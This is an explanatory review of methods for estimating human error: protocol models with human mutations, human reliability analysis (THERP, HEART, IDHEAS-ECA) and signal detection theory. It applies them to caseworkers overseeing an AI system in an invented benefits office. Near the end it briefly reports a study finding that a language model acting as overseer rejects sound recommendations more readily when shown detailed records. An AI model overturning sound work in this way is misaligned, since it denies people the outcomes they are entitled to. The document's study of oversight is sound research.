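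Their tool, also called X-Men, makes changes that they call human mutations, in which a person skips an action, adds one, or replaces one message with another. The tool produces a new version of the ceremony for each mutation and passes it to Tamarin.

Their main example is the Oyster card, which passengers on the London Underground touch on a reader at the start and end of a journey. A passenger who forgets to touch out has skipped an action, and may pay a maximum fare of between £8.00 and £19.80. A passenger who touches in with one card and out with another has replaced a message, and may pay two maximum fares. Transport for London already warned passengers about both errors on posters, but X-Men added a way to generate them automatically.

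When a person does something unexpected, the specification may not define how the rest of the system should respond. A strict analysis would stop there and report no problem, even though the engineers who built the real gate may have made it accept the unexpected card. X-Men therefore also changes the machine's part to fit what the person did, which Sempreboni and Viganò call a matching mutation. Some of the attacks it finds exist only in the altered model, so the researchers suggest using each attack as a test case for the real system.

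In *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations*, Quamara and Viganò (2025) applied an extended version to an AI receptionist kiosk planned for the Rome headquarters of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. A visitor scans a booking code at the kiosk, which emails a verification link. After clicking the link, the visitor receives a second code that opens the turnstiles. Quamara and Viganò added a fourth mutation, disorder, in which a person does the steps in the wrong order. They assumed secure channels, no attacker and a kiosk that works correctly.

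They describe three ways the procedure can go wrong. A visitor with several bookings may click the link for a different one, and the system may reject the visitor at the turnstile or wrongly let them in. A visitor may scan the booking code again instead of clicking the link, and the kiosk treats this as a valid action and sends another link. A visitor with two bookings may scan both codes and end up with two valid links. Someone in a hurry with a crowded inbox could plausibly make any of these errors.

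This is a pilot of the method, with no observations of visitors. Its results also need caution because the text and the results table disagree. According to the text, skipped steps do not violate the security goals because the procedure never finishes, but the table lists attacks in five of the eight versions with skipped steps. The text also states that Tamarin found no attack when a visitor shows the wrong booking code, but the table lists two. Quamara and Viganò recommend asking a system's designers whether an attack is real, and these conflicting results would be a good place to start. The analysis also leaves out the kiosk's chatbot, which uses a large language model, so it cannot show what happens when the chatbot gives a visitor bad directions.

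### Combinations of human threats

Some failures happen only when two people's actions combine. Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann, in *Modelling Human Threats in Socio-Technical Systems*, studied these in Danish supermarkets, where customers put empty bottles into a machine, receive a paper voucher and exchange it for cash at the till. They define four types of threat. A "chatty" person discloses information, a "cocky" person gives away objects, a receipt forger prints fake receipts from known information, and an object forger makes fake objects. Forgery is deliberate, so not all of these threats are errors. The model does not record whether a chatty person is careless or corrupt.

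A person may pose any combination of the four threats, which gives 16 possibilities, from complete honesty to all four at once. Bella and colleagues arrange these in a lattice, a diagram that links each combination to the larger ones that contain it. If a property fails when people are both chatty and cocky, it also fails for every larger combination that includes those two. If it holds, it also holds when people are only chatty, only cocky or honest. Testing this pair therefore settles four of the 16 cases, and the analyst can soon find the largest combinations that the system withstands.

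Bella and colleagues compared two supermarket chains. In one, which includes the Kvickly and Coop shops, vouchers of the same value from the same shop had the same barcode. Using Tamarin, they found that if a chatty customer reveals the barcode to a receipt forger, the forger can print and cash as many vouchers as he likes. The other chain, Netto, numbers its vouchers in sequence. In the model, Netto pays out only for vouchers that its machines printed, even when all four threats are combined. But neither system guarantees that the money goes to the customer who returned the bottle.

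Bella and colleagues had no design documents and worked out the systems from vouchers, patents and visits to shops, so they found the attacks in their reconstruction of the systems. They also proposed a design that replaces the voucher with an electronic purchase receipt linked to the customer's identity. This design satisfied all five of their security properties against every combination. They warn that the design could let the machines track what customers drink, and that nobody would get a refund if the identity service went down.

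The invented office could use a lattice to examine a rule such as "the caseworker named in the record made the decision". If caseworkers log in with only a password, one chatty caseworker can break the rule. If they also need a pass card, breaking it requires either a caseworker who is both chatty and cocky, or a chatty caseworker and someone who can forge the card.

### False warnings and missing frequencies

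One objection to modelling an untrained human is that a person who will do anything makes almost every system look unsafe. Basin and colleagues concede that no protocol can keep a secret that an untrained person knows, because the attacker only has to ask for it. Askarpour reports a similar problem, that adding Hollnagel's forms of error to a formal model by hand produces too many "false negatives". The suggested remedy is to give each form a probability, so the term seems to mean false warnings about errors that hardly ever happen.

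The results for the six login methods answer much of the objection, because the untrained human did not make everything fail and the methods could still be compared. Even when the customer was untrained, Cronto, Google 2-Step and one-time passwords by text message all established that she had recently taken part, and Phoolproof also protected her payments. Where a method failed, adding one rule at a time showed what the customer needed to know. The objection is a good reason not to read each warning as a prediction, but the untrained human is still useful for comparing designs.

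Modelling fewer kinds of error reduces false warnings but also misses real problems. X-Men tries only the mutations on its list, and the skilled human model includes only the mistakes the analyst thought of. Basin and colleagues say that most people fit neither of their models neatly, and that combining the two would be more realistic but would greatly increase the number of runs to check.

False reassurance may be the greater danger for an office that has just received a security proof. "Secure for a customer who compares payments" means secure for a customer who compares every payment. Basin and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to recognise fraudulent websites even though the experimenters had told them to look for such sites.

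None of these analyses shows how often an error happens. In the invented office, opening the wrong file and misreading the period on a payslip can both send out a wrong decision, so a model checker would report both. Caseworkers open the wrong file twice in 1,000 cases and usually notice within a minute. If they misread the period on one payslip in 50, that error deserves attention first. Wang and Pinto describe an extension, probabilistic model checking, that can calculate whether the chance of an eventual failure stays below a set limit. To use it, the office would need a human error probability for each step.

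## Estimating how often errors happen

Human reliability analysis is a family of methods for estimating human error probabilities. A human error probability is the share of attempts at a defined task that a person is expected to fail under stated conditions. A probability of 0.02 means two failures in every 100 attempts, on average. Engineers developed these methods mainly for nuclear plants, where a risk assessment has to cover the crew as well as the pumps and valves.

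### The procedure

The analyst first defines the failure and the occasions on which it could happen. Suppose the caseworkers in the invented benefits office miss eight of the 20 wrong decisions the AI system proposes in a day. Their probability of missing a wrong decision is 8/20, or 0.4. Dividing the eight misses by all 1,000 proposals gives 0.008, which looks fifty times better but mostly reflects how rarely the AI system is wrong.

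Next, the analyst breaks the task into steps. Suppose all 20 wrong decisions contain an income figure that the claimant's payslip would contradict. To catch one, a caseworker has to open the payslip, read the pay period correctly and notice that the proposal has a different figure. A 1983 guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, recommends that operators talk or walk the analyst through the task until the analyst could do it too. It also warns against assuming "that something that should be done will always be done".

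Analysts then give each step a base probability of error, taken from published tables, data or expert judgement. Suppose a caseworker fails to open the proof of income with probability 0.1, misreads the pay period with probability 0.02 and overlooks the difference with probability 0.05. She catches the error only if all three steps succeed, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.84. She misses it with probability 0.16, so the office misses about three of its 20 wrong decisions a day. Analysts usually draw the steps as an event tree, which branches into success and failure at each step, and multiply the probabilities along each path.

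The base probabilities assume ordinary conditions, so the analyst adjusts them for performance-influencing factors such as time pressure. If time pressure doubled all three probabilities, the chance of a miss would rise to 0.31, and the office would miss about six wrong decisions a day.

So far the calculation treats the steps as independent. But a caseworker who is too tired to open the document carefully may also be too tired to compare the figures, and the analyst has to allow for this. The last adjustment is for recovery, the chance that somebody notices the error in time to correct it. The NRC guide suggests leaving recovery until late in the analysis, because if an error is already rare enough, the analyst doesn't need to estimate recovery for it. The invented office has few chances of recovery, since caseworkers get no feedback that day. If claimants reported a third of the misses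 before payment, the number left uncorrected would fall from six to four.

### THERP, HEART and SPAR-H

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) was the first of these methods to become widely used. Its main reference is Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983), by Alan Swain and H. E. Guttmann. THERP works step by step, as in the example above, and the handbook supplies tables of error probabilities for generic tasks. When no entry matches, the analyst uses the figure for a task that demands similar behaviour, even if the equipment is different. If a control panel is poorly labelled, the analyst moves the figure towards the top of its uncertainty range.

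The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams developed in the 1980s, is quicker. The analyst chooses one base probability for the type of task and then identifies the conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect, and the analyst judges what proportion of that maximum applies:

Assessed effect = (maximum effect − 1) × proportion + 1

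Human error probability = base probability × the assessed effect of every condition

In a standard worked example, an inexperienced plant operator must follow a procedure to isolate a bypass route. He is in the seventh hour of his shift, there are rumours that the plant will close, and managers want to keep it running despite overdue maintenance. The base probability of error for this type of task is 0.003.

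| Condition | Maximum effect | Proportion | Assessed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperience | 3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| The task needs the opposite of his usual technique | 6 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| He misjudges the risk | 4 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
| Conflicting objectives | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Low morale | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.12 |

The result is 0.003 × 1.8 × 6.0 × 3.4 × 2.2 × 1.12, or about 0.27, so the operator would fail more than one time in four.

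The proportions are judgements, and the estimate depends heavily on them. An analyst who halved all five would get 0.055 for the same operator, about a fifth of the original estimate. Williams never fully released the data behind the conditions, so other researchers cannot check whether inexperience at most triples the error rate.

SPAR-H, an NRC method, is simpler still. It divides human activity into diagnosis and action, gives each a base probability of error, and multiplies that probability by values for eight factors: available time, stress, experience and training, complexity, ergonomics, procedures, fitness for duty and work processes. Baweja, Coles and colleagues point out in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* (2023) that this multiplication can produce a probability above 1. HEART has the same weakness. With all five of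 the operator's conditions at their maximum, its multiplier is 216, so any base probability above 0.005 would give a result above 1.

### IDHEAS-ECA

Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, describe a newer method that the NRC built for situations its older ones did not cover, such as the use of portable emergency equipment. IDHEAS-ECA starts from what the person's mind has to do. The NRC report defines five functions, which would look like this in the invented office:

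| Function | What it involves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing cues or gathering information | The caseworker sees that the payslip covers one week |
| Understanding | Fitting the information together to make sense of the situation | She realises that the AI system treated weekly pay as monthly |
| Decisionmaking | Weighing options and choosing a plan | She decides to correct the amount without telephoning the claimant |
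| Action execution | Carrying out the plan | She enters the right amount |
| Interteam coordination | Working with other teams | She tells the technicians who maintain the AI system |

The failure of any function is called a cognitive failure mode. The analyst decides which failure modes could make the task fail, and then which of 20 performance-influencing factors apply. The factors cover the environment, the system, the personnel and the task. Three of them set the base probability: how familiar the situation is, how available and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17, which include fatigue, training and screen design, modify it.

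Baweja and colleagues give the formula for one failure mode. In simplified notation:

HEP = [1 − (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)] × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] ÷ R

HEP is the human error probability. The b terms are the base probabilities from the three base factors, the w terms are the weights of the modifying factors, and R is a recovery factor. A modifying factor with a weight of 2 doubles the probability on its own.

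Suppose a caseworker fails to detect the pay period either because the scan is faint (base probability 0.02) or because the claimant has several payslips (0.05). The third base factor adds nothing here. The chance that at least one of these causes a failure is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 0.069. Time pressure has a weight of 2 and the cluttered screen 1.5, so the multiplier is 1 + (2 − 1) + (1.5 − 1), or 2.5. Without any recovery, the probability that she fails to detect the period is 0.069 × 2.5, or about 0.17. These inputs are invented, and a real analysis would take them from the NRC's tables. The analyst repeats the calculation for each failure mode and combines the results.

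IDHEAS-ECA also estimates the probability that a person who makes no mistakes still runs out of time, by comparing the distribution of times the task requires with the time available. At a nuclear plant, the available time depends on physical events, such as the water in a steam generator reaching a certain level. At the office, it depends on the daily target, which allows 90 seconds for a 115-second check. If a caseworker cuts the check short to keep up, her lack of time shows up as a detection failure. Including it both as a time failure and as a weight on the probability of a detection failure would count it twice.

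Baweja and colleagues, at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, looked for evidence to support the formula by reviewing earlier methods and interviewing eight people who had developed or studied them. None of the methods they discussed separated base factors from modifying factors in this way. Most of the methods multiplied factors, but the developers generally described this as historical convention. The few published tests seemed to support adding them instead, but most of the developers believed factors affect one another, which might be a reason to multiply. Baweja and colleagues concluded that researchers need new experiments, perhaps on three factors at a time.

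The choice between adding and multiplying matters most when several conditions raise the error rate at once. If two conditions each double the error rate, the combined multiplier is 3 if the analyst adds the increases and 4 if the analyst multiplies the factors. For five such conditions, it is 6 or 32. With a base error probability of 0.02, the operator would fail 12% of the time under the additive method and 64% under the multiplicative one.

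### Dependence between failures

Suppose two caseworkers check the same file, and each has a 0.1 probability of failing to open the proof of income. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. But the second caseworker uses the same kind of screen, has the same target, and may trust the first to have looked. The second is therefore more likely to fail if the first has failed, which makes the probability that both fail higher than 0.01.

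THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own equation. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, set them out as follows, where k is the second person's failure probability with no dependence:

| Dependence | Probability that the second fails if the first has | With k = 0.1 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.1 | 0.01 |
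| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.145 | 0.0145 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The 1980 draft of the THERP handbook, an NRC publication, lists the same conditional probabilities in rounded form, including 0.23 for moderate dependence and 0.55 for high. Each equation raises k by a fixed share of the gap between k and 1: 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. With high dependence, the second check still helps, but both checks fail together more than five times as often as they would if they were independent.

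The draft handbook also gives a hypothetical example in which one early slip causes several later ones. A technician calibrates three safety instruments. If each calibration goes wrong independently with probability 0.01, all three go wrong one time in a million. But suppose he sets up his test equipment badly, again with probability 0.01. Half the time, the fault calls for only a small adjustment to each instrument. He accepts the first adjustment without question, becomes suspicious at the second nine times out of ten, and otherwise accepts the third. In the other half, the adjustments are large, and he accepts all three only one time in a thousand. He therefore gets all three instruments wrong about one time in 2,000, or 500 times as often as if the errors were independent.

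Dependence between errors can lower the overall chance of failure when a job succeeds only if every step goes right, because the failures tend to happen on the same occasions. It raises that chance when one success would have been enough, as with a second check.

Little evidence supports the shares of 5%, 14% and 50%. The draft handbook calls its values interim, and its compilers chose them because they looked believable. The compilers had rejected an earlier scheme of roughly 25%, 50% and 75% because the jump from zero to low dependence was too large, and a logarithmic scale because it gave unrealistically low probabilities of joint failure. Yang and Park note that analysts have used the equations unchanged for more than four decades, although the handbook recommended revising them as data came in.

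Yang and Park tried to measure the share from experiments in which students operated a simplified nuclear simulator. If the first action failed w times and both actions failed m times, then:

Degree of dependence (%) = 100 × (m − wk) / (w × (1 − k))

Estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%, all well above THERP's low level. Each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials and one or two double failures. Every listed pair had at least one double failure, so pairs with no dependence could not appear. The calculation also required assuming a value of 0.001 for k. The results are preliminary, and because they concern one person's successive actions, they provide little evidence about two caseworkers. The office can still use the formula. If the first caseworker missed ten wrong decisions, the second missed four of those ten, and k was 0.1, the degree of dependence would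 be 33%, between THERP's moderate and high levels.

Until it has such counts, the office has to judge the level from the circumstances. A newer NRC model accounts for how the first failure changes the context of later actions. According to *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* (Chang, 2024), the relevant factors are whether two actions involve the same system, people, place and procedure, and whether they happen close together in time. Two caseworkers who read the same explanation from the AI system on the same screen would have most of these links.

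### Error databases and simulator tests

The NRC collects the evidence behind IDHEAS-ECA in a database called IDHEAS-DATA. Chang explains that the database draws on nuclear simulators, maintenance records, published experiments, expert judgement and data from other fields such as air traffic control. Limited early comparisons of simulator and maintenance data showed differences in human reliability that were too large to ignore, and the NRC does not yet know why.

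SACADA, one of the main simulator databases along with HuREX, records how crews perform during training and the conditions they faced. In one scenario, 14 crews had to notice that a cooling water pump had stopped. The alarm panel had been dark until then, no procedure told them to look, and nothing foreseeable made the signal hard to see. One crew missed it, and the trainers mentioned poor practices and the lack of a questioning attitude in their comments.

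One failure in 14 crews is a rate of 7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about a third. Even zero failures would have been compatible with a true probability of 0.001 or 0.1. This limits what any simulator test can establish about the small probabilities that nuclear analysts often predict.

The best-known tests of human reliability analysis (HRA) methods are the International and US HRA Empirical Studies. Researchers compared various methods' assessments with how operating crews performed in simulated events, some of them at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Such a comparison can show whether analysts identified the actions that crews found difficult, and for the right reasons. With a handful of crews, it is a much weaker test of whether a probability should have been 0.01 or 0.001. In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability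 Analysis*, Levine (2025) uses the US study to test new models of how errors arise, but still lists the lack of validated models and data as a main obstacle to accuracy.

Barry Kirwan tested THERP, HEART and a third method in the 1990s and found that HEART was reasonably accurate, but not clearly better or worse than the others. Different analysts using THERP have also produced very different estimates for the same task. Chang says the NRC's IDHEAS project was meant to reduce the variation between analysts and between methods.

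Analysts can still be inconsistent when they use the newer method, IDHEAS-ECA. When an NRC working group applied it to the operator actions in the agency's risk models, it was unclear when an analyst could leave out failures of understanding or decisionmaking. Some factors have ten levels, and analysts could not confidently choose between them. Three entries describe a missing check by a second person in slightly different words, so an analyst could easily pick the wrong one or count the same problem twice. In 2024, the NRC was writing a more detailed guide to make analysts more consistent.

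### Estimates with sparse data

Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, studied how scarce data affect error estimates. New reactor designs rely more on automation than the older plants that supply most of the error data. They built a simplified version of the IDHEAS-ECA formula and gave it 21 rows of synthetic error counts, arranged to resemble the NRC's database. They first treated every value in a chosen range as equally likely, then used the counts to narrow the range.

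They expressed the uncertainty as the ratio of a high estimate (the 95th percentile) to a low one (the 5th). The ratio was between 1.9 and 3.6 in three example cases, which they consider comparable to the uncertainty in other inputs to a nuclear risk assessment. They report that the ratio could reach 5 to 10 for conditions with fewer than three data entries.

These figures may be too reassuring for the invented office. Radziszewski and Sakurahara assumed that no condition could multiply the error rate by more than five. Even for a condition with no data, that assumption alone keeps the ratio for its weight to about 4. Nobody has shown that this limit holds for a caseworker who reads an AI system's confident explanation before looking at the evidence.

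If the probability of missing a wrong decision is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5, the office misses between two and ten of the day's 20 wrong decisions. Even though the upper bound is only five times the lower, the range is too wide for the manager to know whether two or eight go out each day.

### Overseers of AI systems

The procedure applies to overseers of AI much better than the numbers do. An office needs no nuclear data to define what counts as missing a wrong decision, divide the check into steps and list the conditions under which it is done.

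The published probabilities mostly describe control room work, where procedures usually direct the crew to the signals it needs. In SACADA, crews that failed to detect a signal had mostly been relying on their own awareness of the situation. A caseworker's task is harder because she has to rely on her own awareness all day, with nothing to mark the 20 wrong proposals among the 1,000. She also sees a proposed answer and may follow it instead of checking the evidence, which is called automation bias.

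Analysts have begun trying to fit such errors into existing methods. A wiki page called *idheas eca* treats automation bias as a failure of decisionmaking, and the AI system's reliability as a factor that affects how probable that failure is. It classes an operator's confusion about what the AI system is doing as a failure of understanding, and an unresolved disagreement with the system's advice as a failure of teamwork. The page carries little authority, but the scheme is sensible as a checklist. The probabilities would still have to come from people who check AI decisions.

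Few studies quantify human error, even for automated reactors. Radziszewski and Sakurahara searched for studies of very small reactors published from 2020 to 2025 and found eight that did so. Only one used a formal human reliability method, and it applied SPAR-H's base probabilities without adjusting them for conditions.

Other researchers have used an AI system as the analyst. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, Hildebrandt and Arigi (2025) had the language model Claude Opus 4.1 write accident scenarios for a nuclear plant and analyse them with IDHEAS-ECA. Two experts in the method reviewed the result. This could make an analysis cheaper, but it does not produce any new observations of human error, and someone would also need to check the model's analysis.

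### Ranking the sources of error

Analysts often argue that a method can rank the sources of error correctly even if its absolute values are wrong. The NRC's 1983 guide states that the models have not been strictly validated and that much of the data comes from tasks outside nuclear plants. It still recommends sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes one value at a time, to find which parts of the system have a large or small effect on safety.

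The invented office's three steps show why this can work. With failure probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05, the caseworker misses 16% of wrong decisions. If the software made it impossible to skip the proof of income, she would miss 7%. If it made the pay period impossible to misread, she would still miss about 14%. The office should therefore deal with the unopened documents first, even if all three probabilities are actually a third as large.

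The reply fails when the estimates are off by different amounts for different sources of error. Suppose the office compares misread pay periods (base probability 0.02, two bad conditions) with overlooked changes in the household (base probability 0.01, three bad conditions), and every condition has a weight of 3. If the analyst adds the conditions as IDHEAS-ECA does, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.07, and misread pay periods rank first. If the analyst multiplies them as HEART does, the probabilities are 0.18 and 0.27, and the order reverses. Baweja and colleagues found that the evidence does not yet show which rule is right. An office can act on a ranking that is the same under both rules. Where the order changes, it should count both errors in a sample of its own files before paying to fix either.

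## Predicting whether rare errors are noticed

The caseworkers in the invented benefits office could catch all 20 of the day's wrong decisions by overturning every proposal, but they would also overturn 980 right ones. A miss rate therefore means little without the rate at which caseworkers overturn right decisions. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from background noise, deals with both rates together.

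### Sensitivity and cut-off

Each file leaves the caseworker with a weak or strong impression that something is wrong. Correct proposals mostly leave a weak impression, though a few look suspicious because a scan is faint or the claimant's circumstances are odd. Incorrect proposals mostly leave a stronger impression, though some look ordinary. If an analyst could plot the strength of the impression for many files, correct and incorrect proposals would form two overlapping bell curves.

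Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide, and the caseworker cannot tell wrong proposals from right ones. At 4 the curves hardly overlap. The cut-off is how strong her impression of an error must be before she objects. Overturning a wrong proposal is a hit, and overturning a right one is a false alarm. A lower cut-off produces more of both, so she can get more hits without more false alarms only if her sensitivity improves.

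If both curves have the same width, the rates are:

Hit rate = Φ(d′ − k)

False-alarm rate = Φ(−k)

Here k is the cut-off, in standard deviations above the peak for correct proposals, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

Suppose the caseworkers have a sensitivity of 1.5, which is an invented figure, and overturn 5% of right decisions. Their cut-off is 1.64 and their hit rate is Φ(−0.14), or 44%. Each day they catch about 9 of the 20 wrong decisions and overturn 49 right ones. To catch 12 wrong decisions with the same sensitivity, they would have to overturn 104 right ones. To catch 12 and still overturn only 49, they would need a sensitivity of 1.9.

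### The best cut-off

Whether 44% is a poor result depends on the base rate, which is the share of proposals that are wrong, and on what the two mistakes cost. Suppose that a caseworker, having read a file, thinks the proposal is wrong with probability q. Approving it costs q × C(miss) on average, and overturning it costs (1 − q) × C(false alarm). She should overturn it when approving would cost more. With two bell curves of equal width and a base rate of p, this rule gives the best cut-off:

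k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (C(false alarm)/C(miss))]

In the office p is 0.02, so there are 49 right proposals for every wrong one. If both mistakes cost the same, the best cut-off is 0.75 + ln(49)/1.5, or 3.34. The table shows how it changes with the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best cut-off | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
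| The same | 3.34 | 3% (fewer than 1 of 20) | 0.04% (fewer than 1 of 980) |
| About 13 times | 1.64 | 44% (9 of 20) | 5% (49 of 980) |
| 49 times | 0.75 | 77% (15 of 20) | 23% (222 of 980) |

If missing a wrong decision costs the same as objecting to a correct one, the caseworkers do best by catching only 3% of wrong decisions. Together, the four of them would spend 25 hours a day on checking and reduce the number of mistakes from 20 to about 19.75. A manager who saw that catch rate would probably suspect them of not reading the files, but it can be a rational response to rare errors and costly objections. If a miss costs 49 times as much as a wrong objection, the same caseworkers, with the same eyesight and training, should catch 77% of wrong decisions, and their checking would cut the total cost of mistakes by more than half.

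Most of the harm from a miss falls on the family that cannot pay its rent, while the caseworker does some of the extra work that an objection creates, such as making a telephone call. The cut-off that is best for her may therefore be much too high for the family.

Telling caseworkers to be more suspicious only lowers the cut-off, which leaves the office with up to 222 wrongly overturned decisions a day. Better evidence helps more: if a clearer screen doubled sensitivity to 3, caseworkers who weighed both mistakes equally would catch 58% of wrong decisions and overturn only two or three right ones a day.

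The formula also implies that caseworkers will catch a smaller share of the AI system's errors if the system improves. Suppose a new version made two wrong proposals a day instead of 20, and a miss was still 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The best cut-off would rise, and the caseworkers would catch 21% of the wrong proposals instead of 77%. Fewer wrong proposals would get through in total, but each one would be much more likely to go unnoticed.

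### Rare targets in visual search

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In visual search experiments, participants look for a target among similar objects and report whether it is there. Wolfe and colleagues found that participants missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

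A higher miss rate could come from a higher cut-off or from lower sensitivity, and the false alarms help to show which. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 141 people searched one set of displays in which half contained a target and another in which 10% did. When targets were rarer, hits fell from 58% to 40%, but false alarms also fell, from 2% to 0.4%. Putting these averages into the formulas, sensitivity hardly changes, at about 2.3 for common targets and 2.4 for rare ones, but the cut-off rises from 2.05 to 2.65.

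Participants shifted their cut-off in the direction the theory predicts, but only a little over half the distance given by the formula. Their starting cut-off was also not the best one, which, with targets in half the displays and equal costs, would have found about 87% of targets with 13% false alarms. The formula therefore predicts how people will change better than it predicts how many targets they will find.

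Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity raised the cut-off by 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large shift, but did not significantly change sensitivity. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the estimate. In most of the experiments with rare targets, the targets appeared in 2% to 5% of displays, which includes the office's 2%. Few experiments tested rates below 1%, which are common in airport and cancer screening.

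Experience doesn't seem to protect people from the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies in which trained radiologists and transportation security officers also showed it. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices, but this doesn't show that the two groups are equally affected.

In a leading account of the effect, rarity changes both the cut-off and the quitting threshold, which is how long a person will search before reporting that nothing is there. Eye-tracking studies support the change in quitting threshold, because people often never look directly at rare targets. They are also more likely to dismiss the ones they do look at. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* adds that after many displays without a target, people may press the "absent" key too soon out of habit. A caseworker who clicks "approve" before she has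 finished reading makes the same slip, and changing her mind about how much each kind of mistake matters would not prevent it.

### Attention over a long watch

Bainbridge's half-hour limit came from studies of the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in the classic vigilance experiments looked for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A lookout whose attention lapses for two seconds can miss a flash altogether, but a caseworker can go back to the payslip, so her performance may decline less.

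The office can use false alarms to find out what has changed over the day. Suppose caseworkers catch 44% of wrong decisions and overturn 5% of right ones in the morning, but catch only 26% of wrong decisions in the afternoon. If they still overturn 5% of right decisions, their sensitivity has fallen from 1.5 to 1.0, and a break might restore it. If they overturn only 1.6%, their sensitivity is unchanged and they have raised the cut-off, perhaps to get through the queue.

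In *Human Factors in Security*, Speed, Woo and colleagues tested whether people notice a rare target at the end of a long session. Student interns at Sandia National Laboratories searched 1,000 displays for a T among similar shapes, which took about two and a half hours with two short breaks. For one group, only the last display contained a target, and one of the group's 13 interns found it. The researchers wanted to imitate a guard who deals with hundreds of false and nuisance alarms before a real one. They suggest that making guards clear every alarm may cause them to miss intruders. The result is preliminary, because each intern in the group had only one target to find and none were guards.

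Mind wandering may explain much of the prevalence effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched about 1,400 displays online. Targets appeared in 10% of displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the prevalence effect.

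The evidence that mind wandering reduces accuracy is stronger than the evidence that rarity has no separate effect. Statistical models that left out mind wandering fitted the accuracy data much worse. For displays with a target, however, models with and without a separate effect of rarity predicted accuracy almost equally well.

Mind wandering can look like a change in cut-off on ordinary signal detection measures. Suppose a caseworker's mind wanders on a quarter of her files and she approves all of those. Her hit rate drops from 44% to 33% and her false-alarm rate from 5% to 3.75%. An analyst using the usual formulas would conclude that her cut-off had risen from 1.64 to 1.78 and her sensitivity had fallen from 1.5 to 1.35, but neither changed on the files she read. She needs shorter sessions or more varied work, and explaining the consequences of misses to her would not help.

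### Inaccurate and unfair outputs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed signal detection theory as a framework for studying AI oversight. They argue that oversight can be effective only if people reliably detect errors, and they count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Their term "response bias", the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one, corresponds to the cut-off.

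The theory applies easily to inaccuracy. A proposal that treats weekly pay as monthly is wrong by any standard, so overturning it is a hit. For unfairness, someone has to choose a standard before hits can be told from false alarms. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) repeats Langer and colleagues' example of an AI system that selects 30% of female candidates and 40% of male candidates for interview, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. Reporting this is a hit if the standard requires at least 80%, and a false alarm if it requires only 70%. The legal paper raises the question of whether an employer's overseer would have to accept the standard set by the company that supplied the system.

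Evidence of unfairness also tends to come from a group of decisions rather than a single one. With ten women and ten men, the system in the example would invite three women and four men, and inviting one more woman would close the gap. With 1,000 of each, it would invite 300 women and 400 men, a difference that would be hard to attribute to chance. A caseworker in the invented office opens one file at a time, and therefore has almost no sensitivity to this kind of error.

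Langer and colleagues offer a conceptual argument, with examples of how the task, the system and the person might affect either measure. Experiments have begun to test such factors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a single exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list of which answers were correct, so they could work out the fair grade. When the fair grade was 8, their final grades were on average 1.59 points away from it if the wrong grade was labelled as an AI system's, and 1.39 if it was labelled as a human colleague's. When the fair grade was 2, the label made no significant difference. The evidence was the same under both labels, so the label probably affected teachers' readiness to correct the grade more than their ability to see the error. An office may therefore need separate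 estimates for underpayments and overpayments.

Researchers also apply the two measures to AI systems that check other AI systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) argues that a language model acting as overseer rejects recommendations more readily, including sound ones, when it sees a more detailed record of how they were made, because the record gives it more claims to verify. People may not react the same way.

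### What the overseer can learn

The formula for the best cut-off assumes that the caseworker knows how often the AI system is wrong. To learn this from experience, she has to find out which decisions were wrong, and the office does not tell her that day.

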